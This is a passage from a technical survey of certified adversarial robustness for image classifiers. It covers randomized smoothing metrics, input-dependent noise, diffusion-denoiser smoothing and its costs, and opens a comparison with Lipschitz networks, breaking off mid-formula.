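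In the extreme case, a classifier that always returns the same label has p_A = 1 everywhere. Its average certified radius grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases, even though it misclassifies every image from the other classes. Sun and colleagues compare such a classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 for the correct label on every image, using two equally common classes and σ = 1. The constant classifier labels half the images correctly, while the other labels all of them correctly. With 50 noisy copies per image, the constant classifier has an average certified radius of 0.565, against 0.544 for the accurate one. With 100 copies the accurate classifier leads by 0.756 to 0.750, and with 200 or more the constant one stays ahead.

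To test whether real training methods exploit this, Sun and colleagues made three changes to Gaussian training. After a warm-up period they discarded training images with low p_A. They showed the network the remaining images more often if their certified radius was large. They also replaced random noise vectors with adversarial ones of the same length, chosen to cause mistakes on images that the network otherwise found easy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the changes had these effects:

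| Change to Gaussian training | Average certified radius | Radius 0 (%) | 0.25 (%) | 0.5 (%) | 0.75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 |
| Discarding only | 0.515 | 81.2 | 69.3 | 53.7 | 36.8 |
| Reweighting only | 0.512 | 81.3 | 69.4 | 53.3 | 36.3 |
| Adversarial noise only | 0.537 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 55.6 | 44.3 |
| All three | 0.564 | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 |

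The combination gave the highest average certified radius in the comparison at all three noise levels. At σ = 1.0 its radius averaged 0.844, compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS, the best earlier method, which applies different losses to easy and hard images. On ImageNet it achieved 85% to 97% of the improvement that earlier methods made over Gaussian training.

Discarding hard images was only part of the recipe. At σ = 0.25, it barely reduced clean accuracy, and the adversarial noise caused nearly all of the loss. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding alone lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%. The experiment shows that a method can lead on this score while neglecting hard images, but not that every earlier gain came from neglecting them.

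There is also a good case that the progress was real, because a large certified radius on an easy image is a valid guarantee and benefits users who need large radii. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has advanced in this respect. They object that the average certified radius doesn't show which inputs lose accuracy, since a face recognition system could score well without ever learning some difficult faces. They say that existing methods consistently reduce accuracy on hard images, but their own ImageNet results contain an exception. At σ = 1.0, CAT-RS matches the 43.6% clean accuracy of Gaussian training and certifies more images at every radius above zero.

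Sun and colleagues propose instead reporting either the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ or the full distribution of p_A. As described earlier, no single classifier achieves the best-σ curve. The distribution of p_A at a fixed σ shows clean and certified accuracy for the same classifier, so it is more useful for judging how much accuracy is lost in exchange for a certificate.

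### Why σ cannot simply follow the input

Several groups have searched for the σ that gives each image the largest certified radius, then used that σ in the standard formula. The resulting certificates are invalid. The theorem compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + δ and assumes that both use the same σ. If the search would choose a different σ at x + δ, the guarantee does not cover the prediction made there. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about more recent methods.

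Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier returns class 1 inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 elsewhere. At the point (50, 0), more noise always gives a larger radius, so the search keeps raising σ until it certifies class 0 in a ball of radius greater than 50, which contains the origin. But at the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 lowers σ, and the smoothed classifier returns class 1.

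Alfarra and colleagues responded by storing every certified ball and giving any later input that falls inside it the same label. Predictions then depend on the order in which inputs arrive, and two devices that have seen different inputs can contradict each other's certificates. Súkeník and colleagues also point out that this scheme makes the radius formula unnecessary, because one could assign every CIFAR-10 test image a radius of 4 or 5 and probably never see two balls overlap.

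Robustness can be certified when σ varies with the input, but only if σ changes very slowly. In high dimensions, the length of a noise vector is almost constant. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, it is about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. With σ = 0.45 it is about 24.9, so the two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap even around the same image. A base classifier could return one label for inputs more than 26 away from the image and another for inputs closer than that. The vote would then be nearly unanimous for the first label at σ = 0.5 and for the second at σ = 0.45. A smoothing certificate depends on the base classifier only through p_A, so it has to allow for this possibility.

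Súkeník and colleagues turned this into a bound. If σ₀ is the noise level at the image and σ₁ is a lower level at a nearby point, no certificate based on p_A can cover that point when σ₁/σ₀ is below the following values:

| Dataset | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet (256 by 256) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, σ must stay above about 0.48 throughout the certified ball. At points some distance from the image, σ must be even closer to 0.5. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that the permitted relative difference in σ between two typical test images shrinks as 1/√d.

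They also built a valid method within these limits, in which σ rises gently with an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images. This method softened the sudden drops in certified accuracy but did not recover clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at a base noise level of 0.25, clean accuracy was 78.0% with varying noise and 79.2% with constant noise. At 0.5, it was 67.3% with varying noise and 67.4% with constant noise. Neither difference was statistically significant over eight runs. The gap between the best and worst classes did not narrow either.

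### Certifying the choice of σ

The bound applies only when σ changes inside the certified ball. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026) therefore let σ jump between a few fixed values and prove that no jump occurs near the image. If σ is constant within a distance R_σ of the image, and the standard formula with this σ gives a radius R_c, then the usual guarantee holds within the smaller of these two distances because every point there uses the same noise level.

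They obtain R_σ by treating the choice of σ as a classification problem and smoothing the network that makes it, the selector, as well as the classifier. The selector chooses among noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, or 0.5 and 1.0 on ImageNet. It votes over noisy copies of the image, using a fixed noise level at least as high as any it can choose, and R_σ is computed from this vote in the usual way. The classifier then votes with the chosen σ. Either certificate could be false, so each gets half of the permitted 0.1% failure probability. Running two votes instead of one increases certification time by about 60%.

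They calculate the certified radius of each training image at every candidate σ and train the selector to favor the levels with larger radii. These targets are graded, so a wrong choice that reduces the radius only slightly incurs a small penalty. They also use consistency regularization to enlarge R_σ, because the final radius would be limited if the selector chose a good σ for an input but a different σ for nearby inputs.

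The following table gives certified accuracies in percent. For all the classifiers, a denoiser removes noise from the image before classification. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, the fixed-σ classifiers have higher clean accuracy than those with Gaussian training, but at σ = 1.0 their clean accuracy is lower. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, tries noise levels in turn and keeps the largest one that certifies the image.

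| Dataset | Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual | 68.3 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
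| ImageNet | Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| ImageNet | Dual | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet | Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| ImageNet | Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |

The method helps most when a user needs some certificates at large radii. Compared with a fixed σ of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned version raises clean accuracy from 48.0% to 70.5% and certifies slightly more images at a radius of 2.0. Without fine-tuning, clean accuracy is still 68.3%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy is 18 points higher than with σ = 1.0, but certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 is seven points lower.

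A single well-chosen σ is still better at smaller radii. A fixed σ of 0.5 beats the fine-tuned dual method at every listed radius up to 1.25 on CIFAR-10 and up to 1.5 on ImageNet, although its classifier was not fine-tuned. The gains of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% in the paper's abstract are relative improvements over Multiscale at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. At a radius of 0.5, the gain is about six percentage points, but Multiscale's clean accuracy is six points higher.

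An ideal selector would give each image at least as large a radius as any fixed σ would. The actual selector falls well short of this, and a certificate now requires two successful votes. The selector also has to work from a heavily noised image, which makes its task harder.

### Certificates for networks trained without noise

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* describes a way to avoid noisy training altogether. Its reported accuracies are far higher than those of any method above. With σ = 0.5, it gives these figures for CIFAR-10, in percent:

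| Method | Noisy training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | No | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Standard smoothing | Yes | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | No | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 |

The method runs the network once on the clean image and approximates the layers before the last one by a linear function. Under that approximation, Gaussian noise on the pixels becomes Gaussian noise on the output scores, with a calculable spread. The method adds an allowance for uncertainty in the last layer's weights. It then replaces the distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of numbers that add up to one. It draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the leading class comes first, and uses a lower confidence bound on that share in the usual formula for the radius.

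The confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but the smoothing theorem requires a lower bound on the probability that the actual network returns the label under noise. The confidence bound provides this only if the linear, Gaussian and Dirichlet approximations are all accurate, because the method does not subtract a bound on their error. The paper's theorem bounds the distance between the Gaussian-based distribution and its Dirichlet replacement when the output scores vary little, but it does not bound the error of the linear approximation. The derivation justifies that approximation only for small noise, and at σ = 0.5 the standard deviation of the noise is half the full range of pixel values.

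The results in the table indicate that the approximation fails. Standard smoothing measures the vote directly with 100,000 noisy copies of each image and finds a majority for the correct label on 8.4% of images, while the approximation reports one on 85.4%. If both rows describe the same network, at least 77% of the images have no such majority even though the approximation reports one. On ImageNet, standard smoothing finds a majority on 0.4% of images and the approximation reports one on 67.0%.

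Lin and colleagues argue that their approximation is accurate where it matters most for certification, when the output scores vary little under noise. A network that loses nearly all its accuracy under noise does not meet this condition. They also report that networks trained with noise obtain somewhat lower certified accuracy under their method, and attribute this to a poorer fit of the approximation. But training with noise makes a network's labels stable under noise, so a method that measured this stability should give such networks larger radii. The reported 85.4% is close to an ordinary classifier's accuracy on clean images, and without a bound on the approximation error, it is not certified accuracy in the sense used for the other methods.

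## Denoisers and pretrained classifiers on ImageNet

A network trained without noise can still receive a valid smoothing certificate if a denoiser cleans each noisy copy of an image before the network classifies it. Smoothing can then use the most accurate available classifiers without retraining them. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, this has raised clean accuracy from 67% in 2019 to about 84%.

### Why the certificate remains valid

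The smoothing theorem places no conditions on the base classifier and uses only p_A. If D is a denoiser and f an ordinary classifier, f(D(z)) maps an image z to a label, so it can serve as the base classifier. The procedure adds noise to the image x, applies D and then f, and counts the resulting labels. The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) then gives a radius for changes to x itself, before any noise or denoising. An attacker who knows every detail of the denoiser cannot break the certificate, because the proof covers the worst base classifier consistent with p_A.

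A poor denoiser can make the votes less consistent, which lowers p_A and with it the radius or the accuracy, but it cannot make a certificate false. Some defences that attackers broke before 2020 also cleaned the image first, but they relied on that step to remove the adversarial perturbation. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Denoised Smoothing* that their denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the procedure added.

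### Custom denoisers

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each σ and left the classifier unchanged. Denoisers are usually trained to minimise the average of ‖D(x + δ) − x‖², the squared pixel-by-pixel difference between the denoised image and the original. This objective does not measure whether the classifier can still recognise the image, so they also used a "stability" objective, which penalises the denoiser when the classifier's prediction for a denoised copy differs from its label for the clean image. The stability objective requires the classifier's gradients. For classifiers that outsiders can only query, such as the commercial services of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, they trained the denoiser with substitute networks instead.

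A standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5 without a denoiser and 33% with one, while a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 52%. At a radius of 1.0, the three figures were 0%, 14% and 39%. The classifiers used at 0.5 had clean accuracies of 12%, 60% and 70%, in the same order. Denoised smoothing therefore made existing networks certifiable, but it lost more accuracy than training on noisy images did.

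### Diffusion denoised smoothing

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. During training, the model receives a clean image x mixed with standard Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The timestep t sets the amount of noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. The model learns to predict ε, which also gives an estimate of x.

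Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the two kinds of noisy image need matching. Multiplying x + δ by √ᾱ gives an image of the right strength with noise of standard deviation σ√ᾱ. The diffusion model expects √(1 − ᾱ), and equating the two gives

σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ, or ᾱ = 1/(1 + σ²).

Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance, so a noise level σ on the 0-to-1 scale enters this formula as 2σ. The usual noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 then correspond to ᾱ = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The whole procedure is as follows:

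1. Find the timestep whose ᾱ matches the chosen noise level.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the image and multiply the result by √ᾱ to get x_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once to predict the noise ε̂, and compute the denoised image x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ) ε̂)/√ᾱ.
4. Classify x̂ and record the label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for thousands of noisy copies, count the votes and calculate the radius with the standard formula.

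One diffusion model covers every noise level, so changing σ requires no new training. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used an existing diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters. BEiT's developers had pretrained it on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of images, and it labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. Neither model received any further training. The next table compares their certified accuracies, in percent, with those of the noise-trained ResNet-50 from 2019:

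| σ | Base classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | ResNet-50, 2019 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Diffusion model and BEiT | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | ResNet-50, 2019 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Diffusion model and BEiT | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | ResNet-50, 2019 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |
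| 1.00 | Diffusion model and BEiT | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Clean accuracy is 16 to 20 points higher at every noise level. Smoothing now lowers BEiT's 88.6% accuracy by about six points at σ = 0.25 and 12 points at σ = 0.5, but still by 29 points at σ = 1.0.

The advantage almost disappears at a radius of 3.0, partly because of sampling. These experiments used 10,000 noisy copies of each image instead of the 100,000 used in the 2019 experiments, which lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.8σ to 3.2σ. With σ = 1.0, an image reaches a radius of 3.0 only if at most three of its 10,000 copies receive a different label. *DiffSmooth* (2023) tested the noise-trained ResNet-50 with 10,000 copies and reported a certified accuracy of 10.4% at that radius instead of 12%.

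Some noise-trained methods still certified more images than diffusion denoised smoothing at large radii. DRT, which combines several networks, certified 39.8% of images at a radius of 1.5 and 23.4% at 3.0, but its clean accuracy was only 49.8%. At a radius of 1.5, diffusion denoised smoothing certifies two percentage points fewer images, with a clean accuracy 27 points higher.

### Where the improvement came from

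Diffusion denoised smoothing brought in a new denoiser, a stronger classifier and more training data all at once. The experiments in *DiffSmooth* separate the denoiser from the classifier by testing ResNet-50 and BEiT both ways. Each row gives the best certified accuracy at each radius over the three noise levels, in percent:

| Classifier | How it handles noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
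|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Noisy training | 66.4 | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Diffusion denoiser | 67.4 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| BEiT | Noisy training | 82.0 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| BEiT | Diffusion denoiser | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Replacing noisy training with the denoiser changes accuracy by at most four points in either direction. Replacing ResNet-50 with BEiT adds more than 15 points of clean accuracy and about 22 points at a radius of 0.5. Nearly all of the improvement over the 2019 baseline therefore comes from the classifier and its training data. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the noise-trained BEiT used 224 by 224 pixel images and the version with a denoiser used 512 by 512, but the 22-point gap leaves little doubt that changing the classifier mattered more than adding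 the denoiser.

One reason to expect this is that a denoiser cannot add information about the original image that the noisy copy has lost. An ideal classifier working directly on noisy images would therefore do at least as well as any combination of denoiser and classifier. In practice, the denoiser supplies knowledge of natural images that the classifier would otherwise have to learn from noisy ones. It also saves training, since the noise-trained BEiT needed 30 epochs of fine-tuning at each noise level.

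The quality of the denoiser still matters a great deal for a classifier that has never been trained on noise. With a standard ResNet-50, the custom denoisers of 2020 gave a certified accuracy of 33% at a radius of 0.5, while the diffusion model gave 49%. Switching the classifier to BEiT raised this to 71%. By this rough count, the better denoiser contributed about 16 of the 38 points gained since 2020, and the better classifier about 22.

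Diffusion models seem to denoise better because they are trained on a wide range of noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of noise levels and measured how often a vision transformer correctly classified the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% for a model trained on that level alone, 68.1% for one trained on three levels and 72.3% for one trained on the full range.

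The effect of BEiT's architecture is harder to separate from that of its extra data. *DensePure* (2022) tests a Wide ResNet trained on ImageNet alone. With the diffusion denoiser and σ = 0.25, the Wide ResNet had a clean accuracy of 73%, against 77% for BEiT, and certified 67% of images at a radius of 0.25, against 76% for BEiT. BEiT's 77% is five points below its score in the same paper's main results, so the sample was probably small. The two networks also differ in both architecture and training data, so this test cannot show how much each contributes to the gap.

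The clearest evidence on extra data comes from CIFAR-10, where Carlini and colleagues compared a Wide ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. At σ = 0.25, the Wide ResNet had 83.8% clean accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 88.1% and 63.0% for the transformer. Fine-tuning on denoised training images raised these figures to 85.9% and 63.8% for the Wide ResNet, and to 91.2% and 65.5% for the transformer. The Wide ResNet was then less than two points behind in certified accuracy, but still about five points behind in clean accuracy. The architectures again differ, so the extra data may explain only part of the gap.

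### Why one denoising step can be better than many

A diffusion model generates a picture from scratch in many small steps. At each step it estimates the clean image, then mixes this estimate with the current image and a slightly smaller amount of fresh noise. The result is sharper than an image produced in one step, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers recognised the one-step images more often. Although blurry, those images were mostly faithful to the original, while the many-step images contained convincing details that the original lacked.

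Bayes' rule helps to explain the difference. Many clean images x could have produced a given noisy image z, and *DensePure* gives their relative probabilities as

p(x) exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²),

where p(x) is the density of natural images. An ideal many-step process draws one image at random from this distribution. A single step instead returns approximately the average of the distribution, and a theorem in *DiffSmooth* bounds the distance from the true average in terms of the diffusion model's prediction error.

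Suppose a heavily noised image has a 70% chance of coming from a picture of a dog and a 30% chance of coming from a picture of a cat. A denoiser that draws one possible original at random will produce a convincing cat 30% of the time, and even a perfect classifier will then label it "cat". A denoiser that outputs the average of the possible originals produces a blur, but always the same one for a given noisy image, so a classifier that can recognize it will label it "dog" every time. A majority vote over many random draws would also give "dog" almost every time.

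Experiments fit this account. In *DensePure*, using more denoising steps lowered certified accuracy when each noisy copy was denoised once, and raised it when each was denoised many times and the predictions were combined by vote. Carlini and colleagues tried a sampler that takes 18 steps without adding fresh noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% for a Wide ResNet and from 50.8% to 54.0% for the vision transformer. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from the fresh noise rather than the number of steps. However, this sampler needs more computation because it runs the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

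### What goes wrong at high noise levels

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace the errors to the formula for the denoised image. Substituting the noisy image into that formula gives

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂),

with σ on the diffusion model's own pixel scale. Any mistake in the predicted noise enters the image multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that denoised copies were further from the originals at higher noise levels, both in Euclidean distance and on a measure of how different two pictures look.

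A denoising error can blur away the features that identify a class or add features of another class. Carlini and colleagues suspect that added features explain their weak results at a radius of 3.0. If a denoised copy shows a different object, the classifier votes for that object, and certifying a radius of three times σ requires almost all votes to be correct. They support this explanation with example pictures but do not count how many failures have each cause.

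Some of the loss is avoidable, because off-the-shelf classifiers are not trained on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 images that had passed through a diffusion denoiser. Clean accuracy rose from 78.4% to 79.0% at σ = 0.25, from 62.0% to 72.8% at σ = 0.5 and from 38.6% to 61.6% at σ = 1.0. At the highest noise level, the denoised images evidently still contained much information that the original classifier could not use.

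The paper's own method fine-tunes the classifier on harder examples, made by adjusting random noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 73% without fine-tuning, 76% with ordinary fine-tuning and 79% with this method. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 was 40%, 49% and 56%, respectively. The ImageNet tests used only 100 images, which gives each figure a standard error of up to five points, so these gains are less certain than those on CIFAR-10.

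### Later methods

*DensePure* implements voting over random draws. It creates 40 denoised versions of each noisy copy, using ten steps for each version, and labels the copy with the classifier's most common answer. This makes the base classifier random, but the smoothing theorem still applies because p_A can include that randomness. The procedure runs the diffusion model four million times per certified image, 400 times as often as the one-step method.

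*DiffSmooth* denoises each copy only once. It then adds a smaller amount of noise to the denoised image up to 21 times and takes a vote over a noise-trained classifier's predictions. The extra noise helps because a classifier trained on noisy images performs worse on blurry ones without noise. A noise-trained BEiT had a clean accuracy of 76.2% directly after denoising and 83.8% with the extra noise and voting. Adding the extra noise to an already noisy image without denoising it first made accuracy much worse.

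*Consistency Purification* (2024) replaces the diffusion model with a consistency model, a generator trained to jump directly to the end of the many-step process. Each noisy copy then needs only one run of the denoiser, which is meant to produce a sharp image. According to the paper, such a model does not automatically preserve the original image's content, a weakness it shares with many-step denoising.

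Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, removed the separate denoiser. They pretrained a vision transformer on pairs of noisy images, each pair made from one picture and one noise vector at two neighbouring noise levels. The network learned to represent the two images in a pair similarly and images of different pictures differently. Linking each noise level to the next connects very noisy images to clean ones. They then fine-tuned the network on labelled noisy images with the consistency penalty described earlier. The fine-tuned network classifies each noisy copy in a single pass.

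The following table gives ImageNet results at fixed noise levels, in percent, so each row describes one classifier:

| σ | Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Carlini and colleagues | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | The same method, re-run for *DensePure* | 77.2 | 71.8 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | *DensePure* | 80.2 | 75.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 0 | 0 |
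| 0.50 | *DiffSmooth* | 79.2 | 71.8 | 63.2 | 52.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Lei and colleagues | 68.2 | 59.2 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 0 | not reported |
| 0.50 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Carlini and colleagues | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| 1.00 | The same method, re-run for *DensePure* | 64.6 | 57.8 | 49.2 | 40.6 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| 1.00 | *DensePure* | 67.8 | 61.4 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
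| 1.00 | *DiffSmooth* | 61.4 | 55.8 | 49.2 | 43.0 | 37.6 | 22.6 |
| 1.00 | Lei and colleagues | 57.2 | 51.0 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 32.6 | not reported |
| 1.00 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 68 | 60 | 57 | 49 | 40 | 29 |

At σ = 0.25, *DensePure* has a clean accuracy of 84.0% and certifies 77.8% of images at a radius of 0.5. *DiffSmooth* is within one percentage point of both figures. The best smoothed classifiers are therefore less than five percentage points below BEiT's accuracy without noise, if a radius of about 0.5 is enough.

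These results depend heavily on the implementation. The two runs of the one-step method used the same diffusion model and classifier, but they differ by nine points at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.5, which is too much for the choice of test images to explain. *DensePure* improves on its own re-run of the one-step method by less than eight points at that radius, so comparing it with the original figure would double its apparent gain.

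Other smoothing methods also use diffusion denoisers. Sun and colleagues, for instance, built the base classifiers for their dual method with diffusion denoising.

### The cost of each certificate

Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. At that rate, 10,000 noisy copies would take more than four hours. If 1.5 seconds is instead the time for a whole batch, they would take about eight minutes, which is closer to later measurements.

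Lei and colleagues timed most of these methods on the same type of graphics processor. They ran the denoiser-based methods with a smaller vision transformer than BEiT, which has an accuracy of 81.35% on clean images. The table gives the time to certify one ImageNet image and the best certified accuracy at each radius over the three noise levels:

| Method | Noisy copies | Time per image | Radius 0 (%) | 1.0 (%) | 2.0 (%) |
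|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 67.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 |
| One-step diffusion denoiser | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 76.2 | 41.4 | 21.2 |
| *DensePure*, one version per copy | 10,000 | 17 min 8 s | 76.6 | 38.0 | 17.0 |
| *DensePure*, five versions per copy | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 77.8 | 38.4 | 18.4 |
| *DiffSmooth*, 15 votes per copy | 10,000 | 5 min 35 s | 69.8 | 36.4 | 21.6 |
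| Lei and colleagues, 90 million parameters | 10,000 | 6 s | 76.6 | 45.2 | 27.0 |
| Lei and colleagues, 177 million parameters | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 77.4 | 51.2 | 32.6 |

Classifying each noisy copy takes about 29 times as much compute with a diffusion denoiser as with a noise-trained ResNet-50. *DensePure* is even slower, and with five denoised versions of each copy it does not beat the one-step method at larger radii. Its published results used 40 versions with ten steps each, which would take about 14 hours per image at the speed of the 52-minute test.

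Voting after a single denoising step takes much less time, because most of the time is spent on denoising. For *DiffSmooth*, a ResNet-50 on a different graphics processor took 776 seconds per image with 21 votes per copy, including 553 seconds of denoising. A user can therefore save time by denoising fewer copies and voting more often on each. With 2,000 copies and five votes each, BEiT had a clean accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 82.8% originally, and certified 60.0% of images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 54.3%. This required the same number of classifications and a fifth of the denoising. In tests by Lei and colleagues, however, the voting method did worse than the plain one-step method at a radius of 1.0, so the benefit may depend on the classifier.

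The 90-million-parameter network of Lei and colleagues is about 39 times as fast as the one-step method with a classifier of the same size, and its certified accuracy is about four points higher at a radius of 1.0 and six points higher at 2.0. Compared with the original BEiT results, the larger network has lower clean accuracy (77.4% versus 82.8%) and certifies fewer images at a radius of 1.0. It does slightly better at 1.5 and 2.0, but it used ten times as many noisy copies. Its developers trained it on ImageNet alone, so a modern architecture and suitable training can recover much of the clean accuracy lost in 2019 without extra data or a separate denoiser.

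Most of the ImageNet figures rest on only 100 to 1,000 test images because certification takes so long. Certifying all 50,000 validation images on a single processor would take more than four months with the one-step method and three and a half days with the fastest network in the table. Predicting a label without a radius requires far fewer noisy copies, so a user who rarely needs certificates needs much less computation. Hu and colleagues prefer Lipschitz networks partly because they consider the thousands of passes per certificate prohibitive.

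## Lipschitz networks compared with smoothing in the ℓ2 norm

A Lipschitz network gives a label and its certificate in a single pass, without noise or sampling. It loses accuracy because limiting how fast its outputs can change makes it harder to fit to the data. On CIFAR-10, the best Lipschitz networks roughly match smoothing's certified accuracy at very small ℓ2 radii, but smoothing is more accurate at larger ones. On ImageNet, smoothing is more accurate at every radius with reported results for both methods.

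### From output gap to certified radius

A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance ‖δ‖ never moves its list of output scores by more than L‖δ‖. To change the label, an attacker has to close the gap between the top score and the runner-up, and the most efficient way is to lower one and raise the other by the same amount. If the list of scores moves a distance D, each of the two scores can move by D/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2D. The label therefore cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

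R = (top score − runner-up) / (√2 L).

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives an image scores of 1.9 for "cat", 1.2 for "dog" and less for everything else. The gap is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. A perturbation of length 0.3 would at worst reduce the gap to about 0.28, so "cat" would still win. If the best available bound on L were 10, the certified radius for the same scores would be only about 0.05.

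The factor √2 comes from a worst-case bound on the last layer. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, use a tighter bound, which multiplies the Lipschitz constant of all the earlier layers by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer.

### Orthogonal layers

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, so practical methods multiply the constants of the layers. The product can be much larger than the true constant. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave the input unchanged. Their true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. With ten such layers, the product is 1,024.

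Orthogonal layers avoid the problem. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves the length of every vector. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly 1, as is that of any product of such matrices. Orthogonal matrices also preserve the length of gradients passing back through them in training, which would otherwise shrink in a deep network. For the same reason, designers replace the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, with one that sorts values in pairs and discards nothing.

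Ordinary gradient steps destroy orthogonality, so each architecture needs a way to keep it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build a network called BRONet from layers of the form

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

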